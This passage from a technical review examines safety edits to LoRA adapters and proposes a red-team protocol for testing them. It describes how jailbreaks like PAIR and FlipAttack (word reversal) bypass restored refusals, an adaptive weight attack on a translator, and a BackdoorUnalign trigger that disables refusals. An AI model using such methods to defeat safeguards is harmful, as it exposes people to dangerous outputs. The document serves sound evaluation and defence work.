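| JailbreakBench | 67.1 | 10.6 | 7.9–10.6 |
| PAIR | 71.8 | 27.9 | 27.9–37.8 |
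| FlipAttack | 88.9 | 32.7 | 28.2–32.7 |

The JailbreakBench set used here consists of openly worded requests, so only the last two rows test jailbreaks. PAIR uses a second language model to write a prompt, read the response and revise the prompt. FlipAttack disguises every request in the same way, here by reversing the order of the words.

The edit helped a great deal, but it is hard to agree with Arazzi and colleagues that both attacks fail against the translated LoRAs when an attack still succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Under Llama Guard's scoring, the jailbreaks worked more than twice as often as the plain questions. PAIR also succeeded most in the fields where expert knowledge would make a harmful answer most dangerous.

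A separate count for FlipAttack is less favourable than the table. The translated LoRAs refused only 48.8 percent of the 4,226 disguised requests that the unedited LoRAs did not refuse. At least 45 percent of all 4,800 requests in that test therefore still got a response with no refusal.

Their measurements inside one model help explain this. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a language model's internal activations, so they measured how far different prompts moved the activations along it. An openly harmful prompt scored 45.0 before translation, and reversing its words lowered the score to 34.2. Translation raised the reversed prompt's score to 51.2, which they take as a sign that it restores what the reversal had removed. But the unedited LoRAs usually answered open prompts, so a score above 45.0 does not guarantee a refusal. Translation raised the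 scores of open prompts by 36.7 points and reversed ones by only 17.1, so reversing the words still removed much of the edit's effect.

PAIR is the closest thing to re-prompting in these studies, but Arazzi and colleagues don't say how many revisions it was allowed. They also say they compared the same prompts on edited and unedited models, so it's unclear whether PAIR ran a new search against each edited model. Adaptive attacks succeed far more often than static ones against other language-model defences, which suggests that a longer search would succeed more often here too.

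### The most that an edit can restore

A safety edit based on an aligned model can at best remove everything harmful from the LoRA, leaving the aligned model plus a skill. Any jailbreak that works on the aligned model will therefore probably work on the edited one too. For example, Llama 2 often stopped refusing when Nguyen and colleagues just repeated a request.

A fair measure of the edit is therefore the share of lost refusals that it restores:

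R = (compliance with LoRA − compliance after edit) / (compliance with LoRA − compliance of the reference model)

For Safe LoRA on Llama-2 summaries, R is (45.5 − 8.8)/(45.5 − 3.0), or 86 percent. For Neural Weight Translation, R is 88 percent in the main comparison, which uses a LoRA trained with safety examples as the reference. R is slightly above 100 percent for CSULoRA, but this isn't good evidence that the edited model is safer than the original. The difference on Llama-3.2-3B is about five of AdvBench's 520 requests, and an edited model can also score lower by refusing too readily.

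Readers can't calculate R for the jailbreaks because Arazzi and colleagues don't report how often PAIR and FlipAttack succeeded against the LoRAs trained with safety examples. The translator worked nearly as well as possible if those rates were also around 30 percent, but left a serious gap if they were close to zero.

### How a refusal differs from an erased concept

An edit to an image LoRA is meant to block something that the base model can readily produce. An aligned base language model already refuses, so an edit to its LoRA is meant to stop the LoRA from interfering with those refusals. Lowering the merging ratio therefore weakens the block in an image model, whereas in a language model a ratio of zero restores the aligned model's refusals. The models in the translation experiments are an exception, since they never had refusals.

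Restoring refusals also leaves the model's knowledge in place. The model can still write the harmful answer, and the edit changes only whether it does so when asked. Erasure methods for image models are meant to remove a concept, though many only steer generation away from it. Removing knowledge from a language model would often be the wrong aim. In a chemistry LoRA, for example, the same facts can answer a student's question and a request to make a dangerous substance. The model has to tell the two requests apart, and a jailbreak works by making that harder.

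Hsu and colleagues suggest that Safe LoRA could be applied to image models. The method would need a pair of models whose difference represents safety, but popular image models don't usually come in aligned and unaligned versions.

### Attacks designed against the edit

Neural Weight Translation is the only one of the four edits whose developers tested it against an attack designed specifically to defeat it. The attack changes the LoRA's weights but not the prompts. Arazzi and colleagues imagined a publisher who has a copy of the translator and uses it to adjust a harmful LoRA so that it stays harmful after translation. Translation reduced the share of harmful questions that one LoRA answered from 82.5 percent to 2.5 percent, but the adjusted version still answered 85.0 percent after translation.

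In a smaller test, the adjustment offset only 48.9 percent of the translator's correction, measured in the weights, so an edit can have no practical effect even when about half of it remains. Arazzi and colleagues say they don't claim to defend against such a publisher. The adjusted weights point in an unusual direction, but detecting this requires an earlier copy of the LoRA for comparison.

Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers might adapt to Safe LoRA because its method is public, but they don't test this. None of the four evaluations reports using the edited model's gradients to search for prompts, as UnlearnDiffAtk does for images.

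*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested Safe LoRA against a different kind of attack, BackdoorUnalign, which gives a LoRA a hidden trigger that turns off refusals when it appears in a prompt. The attack wasn't designed to defeat Safe LoRA. Projecting about half of the LoRA's layers made the trigger less effective on four of five models, but it still worked often on every model except Qwen. An operator who tested such a LoRA only with ordinary harmful requests could miss the backdoor, because the model might refuse every request that didn't contain the trigger.

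## How should a test decide that a block has failed?

An attack on an edited LoRA succeeds when a single picture shows both the target concept and the LoRA's subject or style, and is good enough to use. Published tests usually check only for the target concept, using an automatic detector. In one case below, the same pictures give an attack success rate of either 0 or 47 percent, depending on the detector's rules.

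Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them, because the rates being compared count different things or measure the intended thing badly. Both problems are common in tests of image edits.

### Target concept, likeness and quality

For a portrait LoRA, a nude picture of someone other than the person it was trained on doesn't count as a failure of the block, because the base model can draw one without the LoRA. A picture too poor to be convincing doesn't count either.

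Here is an invented example, in which a tester makes ten pictures from each of 100 prompts with an edited portrait LoRA whose target concept is blood:

| What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A picture with blood | 80 of 1,000 | 8.0% |
| A picture with blood and the owner's face | 30 of 1,000 | 3.0% |
| The same, at usable quality | 24 of 1,000 | 2.4% |
| A prompt that gives at least one such usable picture | 15 of 100 | 15% |

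All four rates describe the same pictures. The last is higher because it counts prompts, and a prompt has ten chances to succeed.

A single picture must meet all the conditions. Suppose the owner's face appears in 90 percent of the pictures and blood in 8 percent. Multiplying these rates would predict both together in 7.2 percent, but the true figure in the example is 3.0 percent, which could happen if the wordings that bring back blood also weaken the trigger word.

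The nudity scores for *LoRAShield* count nudity whether or not the picture has the LoRA's style, so they could overstate how often the two appear together. Checking for both needs a second detector. The platform has no training pictures, but it can make reference portraits with the unedited LoRA and automatically compare faces against them, using a threshold strict enough that other people's faces rarely match.

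Styles are harder to check. Tae and colleagues used a classifier trained on 129 painters and styles, so it wouldn't recognize an unknown illustrator's style. It never ranked Van Gogh or Picasso first for pictures in their styles from the unedited FLUX.1-dev model, so Tae and colleagues counted a top-three ranking as a success. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts a top-ten ranking, which makes success easier still.

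### Which body parts count as nudity

NudeNet has labels for nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet, armpits, bellies and male chests. Tae and colleagues scored the same pictures by two rules. The permissive rule counts a picture if NudeNet finds any of the nine with a confidence above 0.6. The strict rule counts only female breasts, genitals, buttocks and the anus. These are some of the results for 95 prompts with three pictures each, in percent:

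| Model | Edit and attack | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 52.3 | 69.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD | 0.7 | 9.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Concept Ablation | 10.5 | 24.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Concept Ablation, UnlearnDiffAtk | 0.0 | 46.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 19.6 | 51.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | ESD | 3.5 | 23.9 |

Depending on the rule, ESD's rate on Stable Diffusion is 0.7 or 9.1 percent. The choice of rule also reverses the conclusion about UnlearnDiffAtk's attack on Concept Ablation. Under the permissive rule, the attack nearly doubled the success rate, presumably because the optimised prompts produced bare skin without explicit nudity.

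Under the permissive rule, attacks scored below the original prompts in 2 of 18 combinations of attack and edit on Stable Diffusion, rather than 11. On FLUX.1-dev, the same rule raises the number from 2 to 10.

The strict rule is the better measure of sexual images, because the permissive rule also counts much that isn't sexual. In one evaluation, Tae and colleagues looked at 44 pictures that only the permissive rule counted. NudeNet detected armpits in 26 of them, and nothing but armpits in 21. The strict rule can still miss explicit pictures in which the relevant body parts are small, hidden or turned away.

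Adding up detections can hide a failed edit. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports counts for each body part from an image generator that works at successively finer scales. UCE reduced the total from 1,042 to 646, but armpits account for 381 of the 396 detections that disappeared, and detections in the five strict categories rose from 303 to 345.

Recent papers still use different rules for what counts as nudity. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts a bare-chested man because it uses all nine categories, while *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses four and does not. Confidence thresholds range from 0.45 to 0.8. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) changes the NudeNet version, threshold and categories between benchmarks to match earlier work.

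### Detectors for everything else

CLIP similarity is insensitive to local changes, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and it has no natural threshold between success and failure. For objects and scenes, Tae and colleagues compared each picture with ten prompts, converted the similarities into shares that add up to 100 percent, and counted the target as present only if its share was at least 90 percent. A clearly visible concept can fail this test if a related prompt also matches the picture, as could happen with "smoke" and "dust", which were both in one of their lists.

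Researchers often use Q16 to detect blood and violence. It compares a picture's CLIP embedding with learned embeddings for appropriate and inappropriate content and picks the closer match. It responds to offensive material in general, so a flagged picture may not contain blood. Q16 flagged 35.4 percent of the pictures that an ESD-edited Stable Diffusion model made from violence prompts. This number can't be compared with ESD's 0.7 percent for nudity, because the concept, prompts and detector differ.

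Ordinary object classifiers work well when the target is one of their categories. The *Brain Functional Localization* paper uses one for churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench. For five other objects, it uses yes-or-no answers from a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and respond in words. Such a model could also check whether a picture shows this man with blood on him, which no standard classifier can do.

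*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) adds a model of this kind as a judge because NudeNet can be biased and raise false alarms. The judge isn't necessarily right when the two disagree. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that they may use different severity thresholds.

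Combining detectors catches more inappropriate pictures but also raises more false alarms. *SHIFT* (2026) counts a picture as inappropriate if either Q16 or any of nine NudeNet categories flags it. If each detector correctly passes 97 percent of harmless pictures and their errors are independent, the pair passes only 94 percent. Detectors can also make the same mistakes. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), Q16 and GPT-4V missed the same 58 hateful pictures.

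Human raters are the best reference if they follow a written rule and don't know which model made each picture. In *SHIFT*, two people judged 120 pictures per concept this way. Tae and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers to rate pictures but left out explicit nudity, where human ratings would have helped most because their two rules gave sharply different results.

### How often detectors are wrong

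A detector's sensitivity is the share of pictures with the target concept that it flags, and its specificity is the share of pictures without the concept that it does not flag. Both depend heavily on the pictures used to measure them.

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on real pictures and found that it missed 21 percent but raised a false alarm in only 0.1 percent. On generated pictures, *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) reports that NudeNet missed 4.4 to 14.4 percent, often when the picture quality was poor or the body parts were small. This is a particular concern for edited models, because if an edit lowers picture quality, the detector may miss nudity that the edit failed to remove.

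False alarms can be far more common after an attack. *VisualErase* (2026), which presents another erasure method, counts an attack as successful only if the picture shows recognisable explicit anatomy. By this rule, neither of two attacks on the edited model succeeded on any picture, whereas NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 flagged 19.5 and 30.5 percent of the pictures. Its false alarms included blur, armour, male torsos and puppets. In a check on 83 pictures, the stricter rule correctly cleared all 64 harmless ones but missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones.

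### Correcting a rate for detector error

If a tester knows how often a detector errs, simple algebra gives an estimate of the true rate. The detector flags some pictures correctly and some by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled sample.

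If a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity flags 8 percent of an edited LoRA's pictures, the estimated true rate is (0.08 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05/0.87, or 5.7 percent.

If the detector flags only 2 percent, the formula gives −1.1 percent, which is impossible for a rate. False alarms alone would be expected to produce 3 percent, so the detector can't distinguish 2 percent from zero. The nudity score of 0.02 for the edited 3DM LoRA on DreamShaper could be indistinguishable from zero for the same reason. Chen and colleagues' finding that many flagged pictures were harmless supports this possibility, but they report neither error rate.

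The accuracy of the correction depends on the labelled sample. If a person labels 100 pictures as harmless and the detector passes 97 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for specificity runs from about 91.5 to 99.4 percent. If the detector flags 8 percent of the pictures in the test and sensitivity is fixed at 90 percent, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 8.3 percent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With sensitivity and specificity both at 60 percent, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five percentage points in the estimate.

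The formula also assumes that the error rates in the labelled sample hold for the pictures under test. Because these rates vary so much, the sample should come from the edited LoRA's own output under the same attack. For example, a specificity measured on holiday photographs would be useless for the pictures in the *VisualErase* test.

### What zero successes can establish

A test with no successes doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. As with repeated attempts, n independent trials at a true rate of p all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

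p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four of the prompt sets that Chen and colleagues used, the limits would be as follows if every prompt had failed:

| Prompts | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 28 | 10.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 931 | 0.3% |

Even if a block held on all 28 UnlearnDiffAtk prompts, it could therefore still fail one time in ten. If it held on 200 prompts, it could still fail 1.5 percent of the time, and at that rate someone who makes 50 independent tries has a 53 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

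Missed detections and weak prompts both raise these limits. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity flags only 0.9p of the pictures, so the limit for 28 prompts must be divided by 0.9, which raises it from 10.1 to 11.3 percent.

The limits apply only to prompts like those in the test, and not to prompts optimised against the edited file.

### Why ten seeds are not ten trials

The formula for zero successes needs independent trials, but pictures made from one prompt with different seeds often succeed or fail together.

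Survey statisticians handle such groups with an effective sample size. For N pictures with m seeds per prompt, it is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results for two seeds of the same prompt. It is 0 if the seeds behave independently and 1 if they always agree. If none of Chen and colleagues' 500 pictures per setting (50 prompts with ten seeds each) had shown the target concept, the limit would be 0.6 percent with ρ = 0, about 3.2 percent with ρ = 0.5, and 5.8 percent with ρ = 1.

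The difference is larger with fewer wordings. Weng and colleagues describe 150 prompts for each object class, but these are five short templates, each run with 30 seeds. If all 150 pictures of a class had passed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 2 percent assuming independent trials and 45 percent assuming only the wording mattered.

When a test has some successes, a tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, each with all its seeds. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, resamples whole papers in a similar way. In each of 10,000 rounds, it draws 82 papers at random with replacement, keeping each paper's data together, then redraws the detector's sensitivity and specificity and applies the correction. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. This doesn't work for a test with no successes,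 since every resample would also contain none. In that case, it is more cautious to use the number of prompts as n.

### Comparing with the unedited LoRA

To allow for weak prompts, a tester can report the share of the original success rate that survives the edit:

recovery = success rate with the edited LoRA / success rate with the unedited LoRA

Both rates must use the same prompts, seeds, settings and detector.

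In Chen and colleagues' merging test, the edit lowered the nudity score from 0.10 to 0.06 with the traditional Chinese clothing LoRA and from 0.70 to 0.08 with the clothing adjuster LoRA. Recovery, the edited score as a share of the unedited score, was therefore 60 percent with the Chinese clothing and 11 percent with the adjuster. The edit did much more against the adjuster, although comparing only the edited scores would suggest the opposite.

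False alarms inflate the recovery ratio when both rates are low. If the scores are shares of pictures and the detector's specificity is 97 percent, subtracting 3 percentage points from each score to correct for false alarms lowers recovery from 60 percent to 43 percent. The detector's sensitivity cancels out of the ratio if it is the same for both LoRAs.

Recovery can also differ much more between whole models than the raw rates do. In Tae and colleagues' strict results, Concept Ablation left nudity in 10.5 percent of pictures on Stable Diffusion and 18.6 percent on FLUX.1-dev. Relative to the unedited models, these are recoveries of 20 percent and 95 percent, so their adaptation of Concept Ablation to FLUX.1-dev had hardly suppressed nudity.

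The detector rule still matters after this adjustment. When Tae and colleagues retrained an ESD-edited FLUX.1-dev model to bring nudity back, its nudity rate was 1.70 times the unedited model's under the strict rule and 0.94 times under the permissive one. Under the permissive rule, the unedited model's rate is already so high that there is little room for an increase.

If the unedited rate is close to zero, the ratio means little, and the tester should leave out that prompt or concept. Tae and colleagues did this with their 30 objects, scenes and relationships, and kept 23 for Stable Diffusion. The detector recognised each of the 23 in at least half of the unedited model's pictures. The unedited model never passed the test for "two cats", so an edit to remove two cats would have looked perfect. After selecting prompts this way, a tester should measure the unedited rate again with new seeds,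 because some prompts will have passed by luck.

Comparison with the unedited LoRA is less relevant for a prompt optimised against the edited one. If such a prompt produces the forbidden picture, the block has failed, even if the unedited LoRA would not have produced it from the same prompt.

### Checking that the LoRA still works

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* points out that a low flag rate doesn't show that the picture still fits the requested scene. If someone asks for a picture of the owner at a battlefield with blood on his shirt, an edited LoRA that still works should draw him at the battlefield in a clean shirt.

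None of Chen and colleagues' measures of retained function directly tests whether the face or style is still recognisable. The likeness detector can test this on harmless prompts, with its detection rate again expressed as a share of the unedited LoRA's rate. Harmless prompts close to the target concept, such as beach scenes, need a separate score.

The usual measures are also easy to misread. LPIPS compares paired pictures, so an edit that changes nothing gets a perfect score. FID tends to be higher with small samples, so Chen and colleagues' scores from 500 pictures are hard to compare with Tae and colleagues' from 10,000. Two other measures have similar names but opposite scales: a lower In-domain Retain Score is better in Chen and colleagues' tests, while a higher In-domain Retain Accuracy is better in *Localized Concept Erasure*.

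A test has to report likeness and blocking separately, because a loss of likeness lowers the attack success rate even when blocking hasn't improved. Suppose one edited LoRA draws the owner's face in 90 percent of pictures, and 2 percent of those show blood. A second draws her face in only 30 percent, and 6 percent of those show blood. Both produce the forbidden combination in 1.8 percent of pictures. But when the owner appears, the second edit lets blood through three times as often, and it has also ruined most of her ordinary portraits.

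## What test protocol would establish robustness?

A convincing test would let attackers work directly on the edited LoRA with a fixed budget, and would judge the results against a pass mark that the tester set before seeing any images. No published evaluation of an edited image LoRA appears to do all of this. The protocol below is a new proposal based on the evidence in the earlier sections, and nobody has run it. A tester could reasonably change its numbers, but only before the test.

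### The claim under test

"This LoRA is safe" is too vague to test. In research on attacking language models, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that testing against clear product safety specifications should come before testing for abstract social biases or ethical principles. A specification for an edited LoRA has to name the target concept, the kind of LoRA, the base models, the range of α, and the attacker's access and budget. For example:

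> Version 1 of this edit blocks visible blood in portrait LoRAs of adults on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamShaper and Realistic Vision, at any merging ratio from 0.4 to 1. A downloader who has the edited file, the base model and about 11 hours on one high-end graphics card will get a usable bloody picture of the person from fewer than 5 percent of such LoRAs.

The robustness claim is about the editing procedure, because no platform could attack every upload this thoroughly. *Customization under Fire* (Chen et al.) cites a figure of 868,069 LoRAs trained on Civitai in a month. Testing each one for 11 hours would keep about 13,000 graphics cards running continuously. A platform could instead test the procedure on a sample of LoRAs and give each upload a short check with plain prompts and paraphrases.

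A lower limit of 0.4 on α makes sense only if the face is no longer recognisable below it, so the tester should check this by making harmless portraits at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the person is still recognisable at 0.3, the robustness claim has to cover that value too.

A safety edit passes the proposed test if none of 60 edited LoRAs produces a usable forbidden picture, meaning a single picture that shows both the blood and the person's face at a quality worth keeping. If all 60 hold, the highest plausible failure rate among similar LoRAs is 4.9 percent, by the formula for zero successes in the previous section. A developer who wants to allow one failure has to test 93 LoRAs to support the same claim.

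The protocol should also set a pass mark for usefulness, since an edit that erased the LoRA would withstand every attack. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers of language models report how often their safeguards block harmless prompts. For a portrait LoRA, the person's face should appear in harmless pictures at least 90 percent as often as it did before the edit. The tester should separately score harmless prompts that are close to the target, such as a prompt for the same person splashed with red paint.

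A developer who only wants to discourage casual misuse could choose a looser threshold, such as one forbidden image per 100 generated from plain prompts. This is legitimate if the developer sets the threshold in advance and claims only that the edit discourages casual misuse.

### Five tiers of attack

The tiers run from the easiest attack to the hardest:

| Tier | What the attacker does | What a pass supports |
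|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | Names the target concept openly | People who simply ask will rarely succeed |
| Held-out paraphrases | Asks in natural words that the developer has not seen | People who happen to word the request differently will rarely succeed |
| Static attacks | Copies adversarial prompts made for other models | People who copy known attacks will rarely succeed |
| Re-prompting | Looks at each picture and revises the prompt | Persistent users will rarely succeed within the budget |
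| Optimisation | Uses the edited LoRA's weights to compute prompts and embeddings | Skilled downloaders will rarely succeed within the budget |

An attack that succeeds at one tier also counts as a success at every later tier, because a skilled downloader can still type a plain prompt. Testing in this order also saves money, since the tester can stop before paying for optimisation if the edit fails on several LoRAs during re-prompting.

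The test should use held-out paraphrases written by people who did not design the edit, perhaps with help from a language model. The developer should give the tester every synonym and antonym used in the edit, and the tester should discard any prompt that contains one. Half of the remaining prompts should describe blood in other words, and half should only imply it, for example by describing a boxer after a brutal fight. A paraphrase stays in the test only if the unedited LoRA produces images with blood for at least half of the seeds.

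The **static attack** tier uses prompts from published attacks such as Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, along with prompts optimised against other edited models. Passing it is not evidence of robustness against attackers who adapt.

To test re-prompting, an agent and a person each attack every LoRA. Both may change the seed, the base model and α within the claimed range, since a downloader can. The agent writes its first 100 prompts without seeing any results, and the rest with feedback. This shows how much the feedback helps, which is missing from the published results for BEAP. The human testers should know how the edit works, and a prize for each success would give them a reason to persist.

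For each LoRA, the tester runs two optimisation attacks, one searching over tokens and one over embeddings, and a third attack that the developer doesn't know about in advance. Each attack starts from three different prompts. The searches should aim for the person's face as well as the blood. Otherwise, they may produce bloody pictures of strangers, and the edit will look stronger than it is.

### Controls

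Most of the weak tests described in this reference lack at least one of four controls.

As a control, the tester runs the same prompts on the base model without the LoRA. The base model should readily generate images of blood, or the edit has nothing to block. It should not generate the owner's face. If the face detector still reports a match, its threshold is too loose. This control matters most for learned embeddings. If an embedding produces the owner's face on the base model alone, the face came from the embedding, and the image is not evidence about the LoRA.

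Testing the unedited LoRA shows whether the prompts work at all. In Weng and colleagues' tests on whole models, the unedited model produced the requested object in 96.1 percent of pictures with plain prompts and 95.0 percent with adversarial prompts. If an edited model blocks those prompts, weak wording is not the reason.

The tester makes a second version of 20 of the LoRAs with a weak edit that blocks only the word "bloody", with no synonyms and no perturbation. Each adaptive attack has to get a usable forbidden picture from at least half of these. If an attack can't break the weak edit, its failure against the full edit is not evidence of robustness. The human testers should not know which files have the weak edit.

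Testers should count attacks that fail to run separately from attacks that the edit blocks. When Xue and colleagues tested their attack agents on models edited with ESD, 92 percent of the agents' programs ran successfully against the default edit, compared with 71 percent against the edit trained longest. Crashed programs may therefore explain part of the drop in successful ideas between the two edits, and a crash is not evidence that the edit blocks a concept. The tester should repair and rerun a crashed attack before counting it as blocked.

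Testers should report the average success rate using the best attack for each concept, because no single attack works best everywhere and an attacker can try them all. The plain prompt should be included as one of the attacks. In the same study, Xue and colleagues' agents had the highest average success rate, but JailFuzzer, an older agent-based attack, did much better on violence, bringing it back in 69 percent of pictures. Taking the most successful attack for each of the ten concepts raises the average from 51.1 to 62.2 percent.

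Taking the highest of several noisy rates also tends to give an overestimate. The proposed pass mark largely avoids this problem because it depends on whether a LoRA produced any forbidden picture, and a person confirms each one.

### Success against budget

A single success rate does not show how quickly the attacks worked. Suppose two edits each fail on 6 of 60 LoRAs within 500 pictures. With the first edit, all six failures come within the first 10 pictures. With the second, none come in the first 10, one comes by the hundredth, and the other five come later. The second edit is better for a hosted service that cuts users off after 10 pictures, but it is more worrying for a downloadable file, because its failures were still increasing when the test ended.

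The tester should plot the share of LoRAs that have yielded a usable forbidden picture against the effort spent so far. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a similar method for language models. For each member of a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it), the developer plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time that person has spent. The developer then adjusts the curves for separate safeguards, such as account bans, and extrapolates them into a smooth trendline.

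Testing an edited LoRA would need two changes to this method. The adjustment for account bans no longer applies, because there are no accounts to ban once the model has been downloaded. The tester should also report effort in both images and hours, because re-prompting generates many images while optimisation spends most of its time searching. The curve for the most successful attacker matters more than the average curve, since attackers can share prompts that work.

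### A worked design

The sample consists of 60 portrait LoRAs of invented adults. The LoRAs should vary as real uploads do, including in rank, since a low-rank LoRA may not have enough rank for the edit to cover every direction. Training them takes 15 hours at Hawkins and colleagues' estimate of 15 minutes each.

In the first three tiers, each prompt produces 24 pictures, with two seeds for each combination of three base models and four values of α (0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1).

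| Part of the test | Attempts on each LoRA | Pictures from 60 LoRAs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 10 prompts × 24 pictures | 14,400 |
| Held-out paraphrases | 20 prompts × 24 pictures | 28,800 |
| Static attacks | 20 prompts × 24 pictures | 28,800 |
| Re-prompting by an agent | 1 run of 500 pictures | 30,000 |
| Re-prompting by a person | 1 two-hour session, up to 500 pictures | 30,000 |
| Optimisation | 9 searches × 20 pictures | 10,800 |
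| Total | 2,380 pictures | 142,800 |

The tester draws each LoRA's prompts at random from a larger pool, so the result doesn't depend on 20 particular paraphrases. If a prompt succeeds, the tester reruns it with 50 new seeds to find out whether it works reliably or succeeded by chance.

At five seconds each, the pictures for one LoRA take 3.3 hours. The nine searches take up to 7.8 hours more, at the 52 minutes per prompt that Tae and colleagues report for the slowest attacks. That adds up to about 11 hours per LoRA, the budget given in the example claim. Testing all 60 LoRAs takes about 670 hours. Running the first three tiers on the unedited LoRAs adds 100 hours, and attacking the 20 weakly edited LoRAs adds 220. The total is about 990 hours, or a little over five days on eight graphics cards.

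The human sessions take 160 hours, or two working days for each of ten testers. If the agent works in rounds of ten pictures and each round costs 8 cents, as Xue and colleagues estimate, its language-model fees come to about $320 for all 80 files. People also have to check the pictures that the detectors flag. If a blood detector wrongly flags 3 percent of pictures, they will have about 4,300 false alarms to check before the face detector removes any.

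A university group or a platform could run this experiment, though it is substantial and much larger than the published tests of *LoRAShield*, mostly because it uses more LoRAs. Those tests used four LoRAs, so even a perfect result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 percent among similar LoRAs. The tests with adversarial prompts used only one LoRA, which raises that limit to 95 percent.

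### What a clean result would rule out

If none of the 60 LoRAs failed, the tester could conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of similar LoRAs would fail under these attacks within about 11 hours. This would be strong evidence that the edit withstands adversarial prompts and re-prompting at that level of effort.

It would say much less about a longer attack. Suppose every LoRA has the same constant chance of failing in each hour. The clean result is then compatible with this failure rate after ten times the budget:

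1 − (0.05^(1/60))^10 = 39 percent

A test ten times as long would take about 111 hours, less than five days on one GPU. A developer who wants to claim resistance to attackers who would work for a week has to test for close to a week. Attackers may run out of ideas after a while, in which case the true figure would be lower, but a test that stops after 11 hours can't show whether they do.

The result also would not cover attacks invented later. Withholding one attack from the developer gives a rough idea of how well the edit withstands unfamiliar attacks. If the edit withstands the two searches the developer knew about but fails against the third, the developer has probably tuned it to the known attacks.

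The same reasoning applies to concepts, since the design above tests only blood and success rates can differ widely between concepts under the same edit. After UCE erased each object in turn, Weng and colleagues still found birds in 3.3 percent of pictures made with plain prompts, but automobiles in 44.0 percent. They suggest automobiles are harder to suppress because they vary so much.

To claim that a procedure works in general, the developer should freeze its code before the tester chooses several new concepts. The tester can reuse the 60 unedited LoRAs. A smaller run of 20 LoRAs per new concept would leave a limit of 14 percent but should be enough to expose a procedure tuned to a single word.

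### Testing lawfully and decently

Testers can use invented faces and harmless stand-ins for the target concept, so they don't need to make sexual pictures of a real person. A good stand-in is easy for the base model to draw, appears on or around a person, and can be described in many ways. Mud, heavy tattoos and military uniforms would all work. Weng and colleagues used ten harmless classes, such as frogs and trucks, but these don't test whether an edit can separate a concept from the person it appears on.

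If an edit can't stop a LoRA from drawing its subject covered in mud, there is little reason to trust the same procedure to block nudity. Passing a stand-in test like this is weaker evidence than failing it, because an edit that blocks objects well may still let nudity through, as the UnlearnDiffAtk results for UCE suggest.

A claim that the edit blocks nudity therefore needs some direct evidence. The tester can get it from style LoRAs that draw invented adults in an obviously artificial style, much as *LoRAShield* did with 3D rendering. Combined with stand-in tests on portrait LoRAs, this would make a reasonable case that the edit also blocks nude portraits, though the developer should state that this conclusion is an inference.

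Some precautions apply throughout:

- The invented people should look clearly middle-aged, and the tester should discard any face that resembles a known person. *LoRAShield*'s own test on bloody pictures of Donald Trump would not meet this standard.
- The tester never asks for sexual images of minors, for any purpose. Making them is a serious crime in many countries, and a research aim is not necessarily a defence. If a picture looks as though it might show one, the run stops and the laboratory follows a procedure that it agreed with its lawyers beforehand.
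- Detectors see the pictures first. People look only at those that need checking, blurred where possible and in short sessions, and the laboratory deletes explicit pictures after scoring.
- The law on explicit synthetic images differs between countries, so the laboratory needs legal advice and an ethics review before it starts.

The tester should not publish prompts or embeddings that work. Xue and colleagues warn that their testing agents could serve as an automated attack pipeline, and encourage responsible disclosure. The tester would send working prompts to the developer and the affected platforms, and publish only the curves, the scoring rules and the number of successes of each kind. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, which would let others check later whether the prompts had been changed, without revealing them.

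### What existing benchmarks and guidance require

M-ErasureBench, the benchmark by Weng and colleagues, includes several parts of this protocol. It compares the edited model with the unedited one, uses harmless concepts, runs both plain and adversarial prompts, and tests embeddings learned with and without access to the edited model. It doesn't include paraphrases, re-prompting, a pass mark, or a record of effort. It was designed for whole models, so it doesn't vary α or check for a likeness.

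The proposed protocol leaves out the benchmark's attack that uses noise computed from an existing picture, because the attacker must supply a picture that already shows the target concept. This attack brought the erased object back in more than half of the pictures from all three edited models, even when the prompt named the object, which is the case the edits were built to block. Testers concerned about people altering existing photographs should therefore add it.

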